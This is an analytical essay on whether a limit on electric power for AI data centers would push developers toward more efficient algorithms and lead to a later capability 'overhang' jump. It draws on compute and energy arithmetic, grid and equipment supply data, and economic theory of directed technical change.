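# Would a limit on electric power push AI developers toward more efficient algorithms and set up a sudden jump in capability?

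## The question and the terms it needs

AI developers train and run their models in data centers, buildings full of specialized chips that use very large amounts of electricity. In key American markets, the wait for a grid connection now stretches to six years or more, according to S&P Global. Data centers also face political resistance. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites an estimate that 41% of planned data center capacity is in states backing a pause. A developer who cannot get more power is under a power ceiling, a limit on the quantity of electricity it can draw. The cause may be physical (too little grid capacity, too few turbines or transformers) or legal. A developer can pay a high price if the power is worth it, but under a ceiling there is no more power to buy, at least for a while.

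A limit on electric power would most obviously slow AI progress, but some people also expect it to set up a later jump in capability. In the strongest form of their claim, a developer who could not add chips would move money and researchers into finding algorithms that get more out of each calculation. Those algorithms would then improve faster than they would have if power had been plentiful. When a power plant eventually opened or a court struck down a moratorium, the developer would have both the new power and the better algorithms. Capability would jump within months to where it would have been without the limit, and perhaps past it, because the shortage had led to methods that developers would not have found with plentiful power.

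Most people who make part of this argument do not make all of it. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* (2026), a blog post on Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to halt data center construction, predicts that capital would shift to better research on existing computers and to energy supply for when construction resumes. A reader's comment under the post adds the fear of a rapid advance afterwards. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof describes capabilities that "snap back" once a limit ends, but the limit is on training runs rather than electric power, and felipecalerof does not expect a complete recovery.

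The claim is really four claims in a chain:

1. The power ceiling binds. Developers would use more electricity if they could get it, and they cannot escape the limit by building abroad, generating their own power or installing chips that do more work per watt.
2. Developers respond with better algorithms rather than by other means.
3. The ceiling leaves potential unused. If developers put every improvement to work as soon as they find it, capability rises during the ceiling and nothing accumulates.
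4. The ceiling lifts fast enough for the accumulated potential to arrive suddenly. Power that returns one substation at a time over several years would give a gradual recovery.

Any of these can be false while the others are true. Power scarcity might prompt a lot of algorithmic research without causing a jump, because developers used the results as they went along. A jump might also come without any change in research, because a lot of new capacity switched on in the same quarter.

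Scarcity may not lead developers to better algorithms, because they have other ways to respond. MacCarthy and Klaus expect slower construction to push companies toward training less and serving customers more. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from the research group Epoch AI, notes that a company can keep its training runs growing for a year or two by giving them a larger share of the computing it already has. Developers with less computing than their rivals can also copy the rivals' innovations or train on the output of their models, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. The strongest doubt comes from AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), in which the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman guesses that bigger training runs and algorithmic progress do not really trade off against each other. Stein-Perlman asks why a lab that could have made much faster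 algorithmic progress wasn't already doing so.

### How a language model uses computing

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Before training, the parameters are random, so the predictions are useless. Training software feeds in a stretch of text, compares the predictions with the tokens that actually followed, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Repeating this over trillions of tokens is called pre-training. Developers then train the model on examples of good answers and on problems where software can check the solution and reinforce successful attempts.

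Running a finished model uses the same calculation as training, but the model's weights stay fixed. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, the software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

Training and running a model both consist of arithmetic, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication, and "compute" means the number of FLOP available for some purpose. For a simple design in which every parameter takes part in every prediction, a common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token and running takes about two. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand-token reply from that model takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so the training run uses as much compute as thirty billion replies. Each operation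 uses electricity, so for any given generation of chips, a limit on power also limits the number of FLOP per month.

Developers use compute in three main ways. The final training run produces the model the company releases. Research compute goes to experiments, such as trying a new method on small models, generating and filtering data, and doing test runs that produce nothing useful. Most of the rest runs models for users.

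The final training run is the most famous of these uses but probably not the largest. It accounts for only about 10% of all research and development compute, according to felipecalerof. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies publish how they divide their compute. In their made-up example of such a disclosure, 64% goes to research and development that makes models more capable (training included), 19% goes to serving customers, 7% is idle, and the remainder goes mainly to safety work and monitoring for misuse. These numbers are illustrative and shouldn't be relied on. But if the proportions are roughly right, final training runs take less than a tenth of a developer's total compute, and a company under a power ceiling has considerable room to protect its biggest runs by cutting other uses.

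### Algorithmic efficiency, effective compute and overhang

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a model gets from a given amount of compute. In image classification, for example, the compute needed to train a model to a set level of performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates algorithmic efficiency from improvement in hardware, which the paper measures in FLOP per dollar. Under a power ceiling, the relevant hardware measure is FLOP per unit of electricity.

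The corresponding number for a single method is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If a new training technique achieves with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP what used to take 6 × 10²⁴, its compute-equivalent gain is 3. Some methods have about the same gain at every model size. Methods that help small models a little and large models a lot are called scale-dependent improvements.

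Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, both measured against a base year. The two multiply because each new method applies to every calculation the hardware can do. An older example from outside AI shows how large the algorithmic part can be. *Computing Overhang*, an entry in the wiki of the web forum LessWrong, cites a 2010 report by advisers to the US president on a standard production-planning problem. Computers had come to solve it about 43 million times faster, with a factor of roughly 1,000 from hardware and 43,000 from algorithms.

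A developer that quadruples its physical compute and triples its algorithmic efficiency in one year raises its effective compute twelvefold. If a power ceiling keeps physical compute flat and the chips stay the same, effective compute only triples. To make up for the missing power, effort redirected to algorithms would have to raise that year's efficiency gain from threefold to twelvefold.

Overhang is the hardest of the terms to define. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a LessWrong post, says that no consensus definition exists and that researchers use several different ones. It suggests that the best is the extent to which the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up. Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* similarly defines it as the capability that leading labs could quickly add if they wanted to and were allowed to, which can be measured in orders of magnitude of training compute. The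 useful definition for a power ceiling is slightly wider: unused potential for capability that builds up while a constraint holds, and that developers can use quickly once it ends.

Suppose a ceiling limits a developer's largest training run to 10²⁵ FLOP. Its researchers find a scale-dependent method with a compute-equivalent gain of 2 at that size and 10 at 10²⁶ FLOP. While the ceiling lasts, the best model has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. When the ceiling lifts and the developer trains with 10²⁶ FLOP, effective compute reaches 10²⁷ FLOP, fifty times as much. A factor of ten comes from the additional electricity and a factor of five from the method's larger gain at the new scale. The factor of five belongs to the overhang because the developer already had the method under the ceiling. The factor of ten belongs to it only if the chips, buildings and cables are ready when the power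 arrives; otherwise, that increase comes only as fast as they can be built.

### Three things called overhang

People use "overhang" to mean idle hardware, methods that nobody has yet used at scale, or capability that existing models have but users have not drawn out. A limit on electric power would affect each one differently.

"Overhang" originally referred to idle hardware. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, defined the term in *Hardware overhang* (2018) as a situation where large quantities of computing hardware can switch to running powerful AI systems as soon as the software exists. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* raises a standard objection, that anyone with a promising AI system would already be running it on nearly all the hardware they could get, leaving little to spare. A power ceiling weakens that objection because chips without electricity sit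 idle however much their owner wants to use them. But a company that sees the shortage coming can delay its chip orders, so idle hardware would pile up under a ceiling mainly where chips arrive before the power to run them.

A power ceiling could most directly produce unscaled methods, which are ideas that show promise on small models but that researchers can't test on large ones. Only methods whose benefits depend on scale would accumulate this way. A method that works equally well at every size would go straight into the next model, so its benefit would arrive during the constraint. Research also needs compute, and Epoch AI warns in its piece on lead times that scarcer compute may make novel algorithms harder to find, so a ceiling could instead reduce the stock of unscaled methods.

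Latent capability is the further capability that people could get from existing models without training new ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists ways to do this. Users can have a model reason at length before answering, or generate many answers and keep the best. Another way is fine-tuning, a short round of extra training that typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training. In an interview that Tom Reed summarizes, the guest describes a large "product overhang", meaning that society could spend years learning to use current models better even if all new training stopped.

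This latent capability exists whether or not power is limited. If anything, a power ceiling would reduce it, because developers who cannot train larger models have more reason to get the most out of the ones they have. The exception is techniques that use a lot of compute for every answer. They need the same scarce electricity, so a developer might know how to get much better answers but be able to offer them to only a few customers. Those better answers would be among the quickest improvements to appear when more power became available, since they need no new training run.

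### Where the idea came from

The idea began with hardware running ahead of software. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard takeoff*, argued that computers had so far outpaced AI theory that getting AI right could produce a "huge, discontinuous jolt". Two years later Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarized a talk given with Carl Shulman, which argued that if software is the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving in the meantime, and there are enough spare machines to run many copies of the first human-level AI once it is built. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed hardware overhang in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. By 2023 people were using the term in the debate over pausing AI, where the trigger was now the end of a ban. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes the worry that if a ban halts progress in AI capabilities for five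 years while chips go on improving, the first training runs afterwards will use far more compute than any before. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're not ready*, warned that a temporary ban on large training runs, if it left algorithms and hardware free to advance, might end in "extraordinarily fast progress".

A power ceiling does not fit either version exactly. In the early version, computing was already plentiful when the better algorithms arrived, but under a ceiling the algorithms may arrive first. The pause version assumes that usable hardware keeps growing throughout, and a power shortage limits that growth.

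## How tight the power limit is and how it limits computing

How much computing a power ceiling allows depends on the chips and the cooling as well as the electricity, and a developer can improve both without drawing another watt. The compute that a campus delivers over a given period is:

compute (FLOP) = facility power (watts) × share of power reaching the chips × operations per joule × utilization × time (seconds)

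A joule is the energy that one watt delivers in one second. Utilization is the fraction of the chips' maximum speed that a real job achieves. Much of the shortfall comes from chips waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

### A 1-gigawatt campus

Less than half of the electricity an AI campus draws reaches the AI chips, by Epoch AI's estimate. At peak, the whole facility draws 1.4 times as much power as its computing equipment, mainly because of cooling and electrical losses. The computing equipment draws 1.14 times as much as the servers, because of network switches and management machines, and the servers draw 1.53 times as much as the AI chips inside them. Multiplying the three gives 2.44, so on a campus that draws 1 gigawatt (GW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor, about 410 megawatts (MW), or 41%, reaches the chips.

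This example uses NVIDIA's Blackwell chip, which performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to the LessWrong post *Slowdown After 2028*. At roughly 1,200 watts per chip, that is 2.1 × 10¹² operations per joule.

| Step | Factor | Result for a 1 GW campus |
|---|---|---|
| Power reaching the AI chips | 41% | 410 MW |
| Number of chips | 1,200 watts each | about 340,000 |
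| Maximum speed | 2.1 × 10¹² operations per joule | 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second |
| Speed in a real training run | 40% utilization | 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second |
| Compute in a 100-day run | 8.6 million seconds | about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The 40% is an assumption, and Epoch AI has used 30% in a similar calculation. But the total agrees with an estimate for a real site, OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. *Slowdown After 2028* puts the campus at 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips, enough to train a model using about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) puts the campus's peak power draw at 1.2 GW, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP per gigawatt.

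Recent frontier models took around 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). The example campus could perform that much computation in three or four days. A developer limited to one such campus for training could therefore still train a model with about thirty times as much compute as those models, if it used the whole site for a single 100-day run and ran its experiments and served its customers elsewhere.

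### Growth without more power

Under a ceiling the facility's power is fixed, but every other term in the formula can still improve. Better cooling would help a little. Epoch AI assumes an overhead of 1.2 rather than 1.4 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and that reduction would free enough power for 17% more chips. Utilization cannot exceed 100%. Training runs can last longer, and Epoch AI found that their length had grown by 26% to 50% a year. But many now take more than 100 days, and Epoch AI expects growth to slow to 10% to 20% a year because developers in a fast-moving field want to finish one model and start on the next.

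Operations per joule can grow for much longer. The usual figure for the best AI chips is a 40% improvement each year, from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), and a broader set of chips improved by 26% a year. More recent data on whole data centers show nearly the same rate as the 40% trend. Since mid-2024, the record power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and the record computing capacity has doubled every seven months, by Epoch AI's count. At those rates, power grows 2.3 times and compute 3.3 times per year, so compute per watt grows about 1.4 times.

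A campus limited to 1 GW but always filled with the newest chips would thus double its compute about every two years and have five times as much after five years. That growth is substantial, but far slower than the trend for the largest training runs, whose compute has grown four- to fivefold every year.

To get the 40%, the developer has to keep replacing its chips. Epoch AI estimates that a data center with 1 GW of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year, or about $13 billion if the equipment lasts only three years. A developer that cannot get another gigawatt may well pay the difference, because new chips can do more computing than old ones with the same power.

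Some of the improvement also comes from using lower-precision numbers. A Blackwell chip performs about four times as many operations per second on 4-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. At 16 bits, it performs only about 1.5 times as many operations per joule as the previous-generation H100. Developers can keep reducing precision for a while, but a 4-bit number has few bits left to remove.

FLOP per joule probably understates the efficiency gains in serving customers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold, because newer hardware also has faster memory and faster links between chips. NVIDIA advertises ten times as much output per megawatt from its new Vera Rubin system as from the Blackwell generation, but that is a vendor's figure from a single benchmark and is weak evidence about gains in training.

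### How scarce power is in late 2026

According to Goldman Sachs figures reported by Mills (2026) in *The AI race is hitting an energy wall*, about 2,600 GW of proposed power plants and storage projects are waiting to connect to the U.S. grid, more than twice the capacity already installed. The median project takes about five years from application to commercial operation. Goldman also counted 86 projects canceled or significantly delayed since January and tied 76 of them directly to local opposition.

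These numbers are weaker evidence of a power shortage than they seem. The queue consists of power plants and storage rather than data centers, and many of those projects may never be built. Politics caused nearly nine in ten of the delays, and more transformers would not have resolved neighbors' opposition to a campus.

The equipment shortage is more convincing. In *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026), a former official in the UK government's energy department describes waits of more than five years for large gas turbines and five or more for high-voltage transformers, which every large power network needs to raise and lower voltages. *The Great Power Up*, from the law firm Foley & Lardner, notes that the turbine maker GE Vernova has orders stretching into 2028–2030. Horton also cites a Bloomberg report that only a third of the 12 GW of data center campuses planned for 2026 was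 under construction.

Some manufacturers are building more factories to meet the high demand, but Horton explains why the industry is cautious about expanding. Between 2000 and 2005 the U.S. added more than 200 GW of power plants, and then the new demand disappeared. By 2005 the transformer maker ABB was closing plants and cutting a tenth of the staff in that business. A manufacturer that remembers this will want more than a few years of AI orders before it doubles its capacity, so the shortage could continue even after everyone agrees that it exists.

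Yet the largest sites have kept growing. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 MW of power for computing equipment alone, followed by SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 946 MW and Abilene at 824 MW. Five sites under construction should reach between 1.5 and 2.3 GW by 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can bring a data center to gigawatt scale within two years.

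This record makes power look somewhat easier to get than it is. Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion, so the list omits campuses that never got power. According to Epoch AI's description of its method, the two years begin when satellite images or permits show work on the land, so they exclude any time the company had already spent securing a grid connection or ordering turbines. Still, a record that doubles every ten months is hard to reconcile with a power limit that already constrains the leading developers. The shortage seems to mostly affect those who planned late.

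Demand is the other reason to expect a tight power limit. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), written by Epoch AI and EPRI (the electricity industry's research institute), forecast that the largest single training runs would draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030. It also gave more than 50 GW of AI capacity in the U.S. and more than 100 GW worldwide as plausible figures. By July 2026, Ostrovsky's extrapolation for the U.S. alone had reached 100 GW, not far below the 120 GW that all of American industry drew on average in 2025. The increase is probably due in part to the 2025 forecast's low starting point. It assumed about 5 GW of AI capacity in the U.S., but Epoch AI later estimated 30 GW worldwide at the end of 2025.

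Goldman's forecast is much lower, with power demand from all data centers worldwide rising 170% between 2025 and 2030, or about 22% a year. The two forecasts cover different things, since Goldman includes data centers that do no AI work, but the gap between them still affects how much a power limit would restrict computing. None of these forecasts shows that enough power will be available, and Epoch AI notes that its own does not model supply bottlenecks in detail.

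### Too little electricity, or too few connections

Gillett argues that America has enough electricity but cannot get it to the right places. Before a new plant or data center connects, the grid operator has to study how it would change power flows and whether the network needs upgrades. Operators handle these requests in order of arrival, so a valuable project can wait behind several that will never be built. The median wait to connect a power plant rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck — it's energy production* quotes the finance academic Juan Arismendi-Zambrano, who similarly attributes the shortage to large campuses growing faster than local grids rather than to an absolute lack of electricity.

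The best evidence for this view is how much capacity sits unused most of the time. Utilities size a grid for the few hours a year when everyone needs power at once. A data center that cut back during those hours could use existing capacity for the rest of the year. Ostrovsky reports that if data centers reduced their annual consumption by 0.25%, equivalent to about 22 hours at full load, the grid would have room for another 76 GW. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) cites a Duke University report that roughly 100 GW could connect soon without new power plants or grid upgrades. Either amount would cover most or all of the projected US demand from AI in 2030.

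These are estimates of what the grid could carry, and hardly anyone has operated a large data center this way. Ostrovsky says data centers would already be doing it if it were easy. Companies can send some customer requests to a region with spare power, but stopping a training run leaves billions of dollars of chips idle. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* reports that advisers to the U.S. energy department think flexibility reduces the strain on the grid but doesn't remove the need for firm power, which is available at any hour.

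Delivery problems can also be slow to solve, since transformers are delivery equipment and are among the slowest parts to obtain. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, assumes that electricity is the tightest constraint on American computing. Its central measure is "speed-to-power", how soon a project can get electricity, and on that point it agrees with Gillett. Whether the shortage is in delivery or generation matters for the claim about algorithms and jumps, because rules about queues can change in a year or two, while a real lack of power plants would take longer to fix.

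### Why developers pay for a way around

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. In Epoch AI's model of a site with 1 GW of computing equipment, power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and the equipment runs at 71% of capacity on average. Electricity then costs about $590 million a year, or 7% of the $8.5 billion total. Axios' *When (any) price is right* (2026) cites a similar figure from the consultancy McKinsey, up to 7.6% of capital spending on data centers. If the price of electricity tripled, computing would cost only about 14% more. A year's delay would cost far more, especially for a company that had already bought the chips.

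Developers will accept expensive, inefficient or unpopular sources of power if they can get them sooner than a grid connection. The most common is gas burned on site. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, used gas turbines to open a 140 MW data center in Memphis in 122 days, and nitrogen dioxide levels in nearby neighborhoods spiked afterwards. According to Latitude Media, Amazon and Meta are building large gas plants next to their biggest data centers. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* directly links interest in such private power systems to delays in connecting to the grid. But each company that builds one makes the process slower for the next, and Horton finds that even portable turbines now take longer to get.

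Solar panels and batteries are quicker to manufacture than turbines, but Ostrovsky has doubts about them because batteries run down after a few hours. Horton thinks they could supply a 100 MW data center but not one of a gigawatt or more, because a private network of that size still needs custom high-voltage transformers. A developer could build ten smaller sites instead. That would suit customer requests, which computers anywhere can handle, and increasingly it may suit training too. Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses, and Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW training run spread over about a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Splitting the largest run across sites lets it draw more power than one substation can supply, though it does not add to the total supply of electricity.

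Developers can avoid American queues and local moratoria by building data centers abroad, but this brings other risks. Columbia Business School describes India as a rapidly emerging hub. The Gulf states have energy and money, but Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data center expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

Leading developers can also take over computing that already has power. Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI compute still belongs to or serves someone else, so OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the total. Anthropic's spending on compute has been rising about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the world's capacity grew 2.6-fold over the past year. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to its rival SpaceXAI. A national power shortage might therefore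 barely affect the richest labs for a few years, while smaller companies can no longer rent chips. As the top labs' share grows, there is less compute left for them to take over.

### Chips, memory and workers

More electricity would not help much if chips were equally scarce. Epoch AI's guide to AI chips, updated in November 2026, still describes demand as exceeding supply. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026 and that its customers wanted more.

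Memory limits how many customers a given number of chips can serve. To write each new token, the hardware has to read the model's parameters from memory, along with stored data about the text so far. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that for a model with a trillion parameters, this reading takes longer than the arithmetic, so chips spend part of their time waiting for data even when they have all the electricity they need. The article also estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold. Developers would therefore have good reason to look for more efficient ways to serve models even if power were unlimited.

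Skilled workers are also scarce. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, told Fortune (2026) that the data center boom is turning into an energy crisis, which the magazine summarizes as really a labor crisis. A shortage of electricians delays both the power supply and the data center.

Because several inputs are scarce at once, it is hard to tell how much of any change in developers' behavior is due to limited electricity. A lab that economizes on computing in 2026 may be reacting to the price of chips rather than to a shortage of power. Removing the power limit would not necessarily cause a surge in computing either, since chip factories would still be producing at the same rate.

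### Larger projects take longer

Power is also part of a more general slowdown. In its piece on lead times, Epoch AI argues that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it, because at each new scale the developer has to build something it could previously rent or buy.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
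|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Longer lead times slow growth because investors won't commit a trillion dollars without evidence of returns. They fund one step, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide whether to fund the next. When each step takes longer to build, they get that evidence later. On the trend at the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, and Epoch AI's adjustment moved that to about 2035.

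The direction of the argument is plausible, but the size of the effect is mostly judgment. Epoch AI allows that it might be only half as large, and that companies can save time by steps such as applying for permits before they have funding. Some of its examples have since gone faster than it expected. It estimated that Meta's Hyperion campus would take four to five years and reach over 1.5 GW in late 2029 or 2030, but its November 2026 list has Hyperion reaching 1.6 GW in 2028. Abilene was supposed to reach 1.2 GW during 2026, and its 824 MW of computing equipment comes to between 1.0 and 1.2 GW with cooling included. Money and urgency have so far kept lead times down for campuses of around 1 GW, but there is no such record yet for campuses of 5 or 10 GW.

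### Ceiling, delay or higher price

A single campus cannot exceed its power supply until a new line or turbine arrives. A large developer with many sites seems to face only a delay of one to several years and a higher electricity bill that it can easily afford. Limiting such a developer for longer would probably require a law that also covered on-site generation and applied in other countries. Even without such a law, power could become a lasting limit around 2030 if demand approaches the higher forecasts and the manufacturers of transformers and turbines have not expanded enough.

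A ceiling on power reduces compute much more than a delay does. Suppose a developer's power would have doubled every year and its chips improve by 40% a year. Its compute would have grown almost eightfold in two years. If its power stays flat, its compute only doubles, to a quarter of what it would have been. If gas turbines and rented capacity let its power grow by 50% a year instead, its compute falls short by a factor of only 1.8. That leaves a much smaller gap for better algorithms to close, or for any surge to close when the limit ends.

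## When a scarce input attracts innovation: the economic theory

Whether better algorithms would close any of that gap depends partly on how a shortage changes the rewards for different kinds of research. Economists have studied this question for almost a century, mostly for labor and energy. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), John Hicks suggested that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention", especially to inventions that use less of whatever has become more expensive.

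*When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu 2010) reviews some historical versions of the idea. H. J. Habakkuk argued that American manufacturers mechanized faster than British ones in the 19th century because American workers were scarcer. Robert Allen made a similar argument about the 18th century. The spinning jenny spread rapidly in Britain and much more slowly in France and India, where wages were lower, so the machine saved less money.

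In the 1960s, the economist W. E. G. Salter pointed out a gap in Hicks's reasoning. A firm wants lower total costs and has no reason to care which cost falls. Suppose it spends $90 on labor and $10 on electricity. An invention that cuts labor use by 10% saves $9, and one that cuts electricity use by 10% saves $1. If the price of electricity doubles and the firm uses the same amount, the electricity invention saves $2. That is still much less than $9, but the increase might lead some inventors to switch to saving electricity. If the firm instead cuts its electricity use to a quarter of what it was, its bill falls to $5 and the invention saves only 50 cents. The reward for saving an input depends on how much the firm spends on it, and a higher price can raise or lower that spending.

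### The price effect and the market-size effect

Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, turned this into a general model. In a simple version for an AI developer, the two inputs are compute (C) and everything else that goes into its products, such as skilled staff (L). Each has its own technology level, A, which multiplies the work that a unit of the input can do:

output = [(A_C × C)^((σ−1)/σ) + (A_L × L)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

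A_C corresponds to algorithmic efficiency, so A_C × C is effective compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1, meaning firms find it hard to replace one with the other, and substitutes if σ is above 1.

When compute becomes scarcer, the incentive to improve A_C changes in two opposing ways. Each unit of compute is worth more, so a method that gets more out of each unit earns more. Acemoglu calls this the price effect, and it favors inventions for scarce inputs. But there are also fewer units to use the method on. This is the market-size effect, which favors inventions for abundant inputs.

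The elasticity determines which of them is larger. Suppose the supply of compute halves while everything else stays the same. At σ = 0.5, the relative price of compute quadruples. Half as many units at four times the price means twice as much relative spending, so the relative reward for improving A_C doubles. Researchers move into that work until its growing technological lead has brought the reward back down. The process ends where

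A_C / A_L is proportional to (C / L)^(σ−1)

| σ | Relative price of compute at first | Relative spending on compute at first | A_C / A_L in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 4 | × 2 | × 1.4 |
| 0.61 | × 3.1 | × 1.6 | × 1.3 |
| 1 | × 2 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 2 | × 1.4 | × 0.7 | × 0.5 |

At σ = 2, firms replace compute so readily that its price rises only 41% and they spend less on it than before. Researchers then move away from technology that favors compute, and its level falls by half relative to other technology. In this case, a shortage would have the opposite effect from the one Hicks expected.

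Even at σ = 0.5, the efficiency gain only partly offsets the lost compute. With half as much compute and 1.4 times the relative efficiency, relative effective compute is about 70% of its old level. The result also concerns the ratio A_C / A_L, which can rise because algorithms improve faster, everything else improves more slowly, or both.

A different assumption about research gives a stronger response. *Green Innovation and Climate Policies* (Hémous, 2024) presents a model of energy use in which each success improves an existing technology by a fixed percentage, so a field that has already advanced far gains more from the next success. With σ below 1, research then keeps favoring the scarce input until the two effective inputs are growing at the same rate. Halving the energy supply would eventually double relative energy efficiency, closing the gap completely. However, this may take decades,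 and a developer waiting for a substation cares about the next two or three years.

### More research, or only a different mix

In a 2010 paper, Acemoglu shows that scarcity of an input encourages technological advances overall if they lower that input's marginal product, meaning the additional output from one more unit, and discourages them if they raise it. For example, a machine that replaces weavers makes an additional weaver less useful, so it is most valuable where weavers are scarce, while a tool that makes every weaver more productive is most valuable where there are plenty of weavers to use it.

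Scarcity never encourages advances when the production function is Cobb-Douglas, the standard form in which σ is exactly 1. For technology that makes each unit of the scarce input do more work, Acemoglu derives a condition that, with constant returns to scale, simplifies to:

σ + the scarce input's share of total costs < 1

The reason is that the payoff from such an invention is proportional to the input's cost share multiplied by total output. When the inputs are complements, a shortage raises the scarce input's cost share but lowers output. Both cases below assume that compute halves and σ is 0.5.

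| | Compute is 30% of costs | Compute is 70% of costs |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output | −23% | −41% |
| Compute's share of costs afterwards | 46% | 82% |
| Payoff from better algorithms | +18% | −31% |
| Payoff from other inventions | −41% | −65% |

In both cases the payoff from better algorithms doubles relative to the payoff from other inventions, so a developer with a fixed research staff would move people toward algorithms. But if compute is 70% of costs, both payoffs fall, and a developer that sets its research budget by expected returns would cut that budget while giving algorithms a larger share of it. The 70% case is probably closer to AI developers' situation, because compute is a very large expense for them.

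The 2010 paper also gives a reason to doubt that a shortage would leave developers better off in the end. If competing firms choose technology purely for themselves, they have already picked what works best with the inputs they have. A shortage may lead them to choose a different technology, but they would be worse off with it than with the original if the old supply came back. Stein-Perlman's doubt about faster algorithmic progress rests on similar reasoning.

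If inventions spread, however, a shortage that leads every firm to do more research can raise output for all of them, because a firm that gets only part of the benefit from its research does too little of it. AI developers do copy each other's methods, and this seems to be the best theoretical reason to think a power ceiling could do some lasting good for AI progress. The ceiling would still have to raise the payoff from algorithmic research in absolute terms.

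### A developer's four uses of staff

A developer whose electric power is capped can assign its technical staff to improve algorithms, develop more efficient chips, get more power, or add new capabilities, such as handling a kind of task its models cannot yet do.

A 10% improvement in power, operations per joule or algorithmic efficiency raises effective compute by 10%, whatever the levels of the other two. In the model, σ among these three is 1, so a power shortage gives a developer no reason to move people from chips to algorithms or the other way around. The developer should choose whichever offers the next 10% most cheaply. Many developers buy chips from NVIDIA and leave most of the hardware work to its engineers, so their own staff would mostly work on algorithms and low-level software.

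Getting more power may be even cheaper, as long as the limit is not absolute. According to Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers*, developers have a commercial reason to pay twice as much for electricity if it brings revenue forward. Even in a high-cost case, the extra cost of on-site gas over grid power is only 2% to 6% of revenue. CRA's *The economics behind data center growth* (2025) estimates that a hyperscaler, a company that runs very large data centers, would pay almost 25% more for energy that arrives a year sooner. The two papers measure different things, but neither suggests that developers would turn to more efficient algorithms first.

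Carmakers' response to fuel prices is a partial precedent. Hémous describes a study of this response that used car patents from 1978 to 2005. A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 8% fewer patents on fossil-fuel engine technology unrelated to efficiency. Patents on making such engines more efficient rose by less than 3%, too little to distinguish from no change. Expensive fuel discouraged ordinary engine research more clearly than it encouraged research on efficient engines. Patents are only a rough measure of innovation, but the result is a reason not to assume that a costly input mainly leads people to use it more efficiently.

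The theory is most informative about new capabilities, because staff who work on them are not working on effective compute. New capabilities and effective compute are complements if customers need both. For example, an agent that can manage a month-long project is worth little to a developer that can run only a few hundred of them. Under a power ceiling, that developer would gain more from making the agent use less electricity than from enabling it to manage a second kind of project. But a new capability may let a developer charge more for each token, and so earn more from the same electricity.

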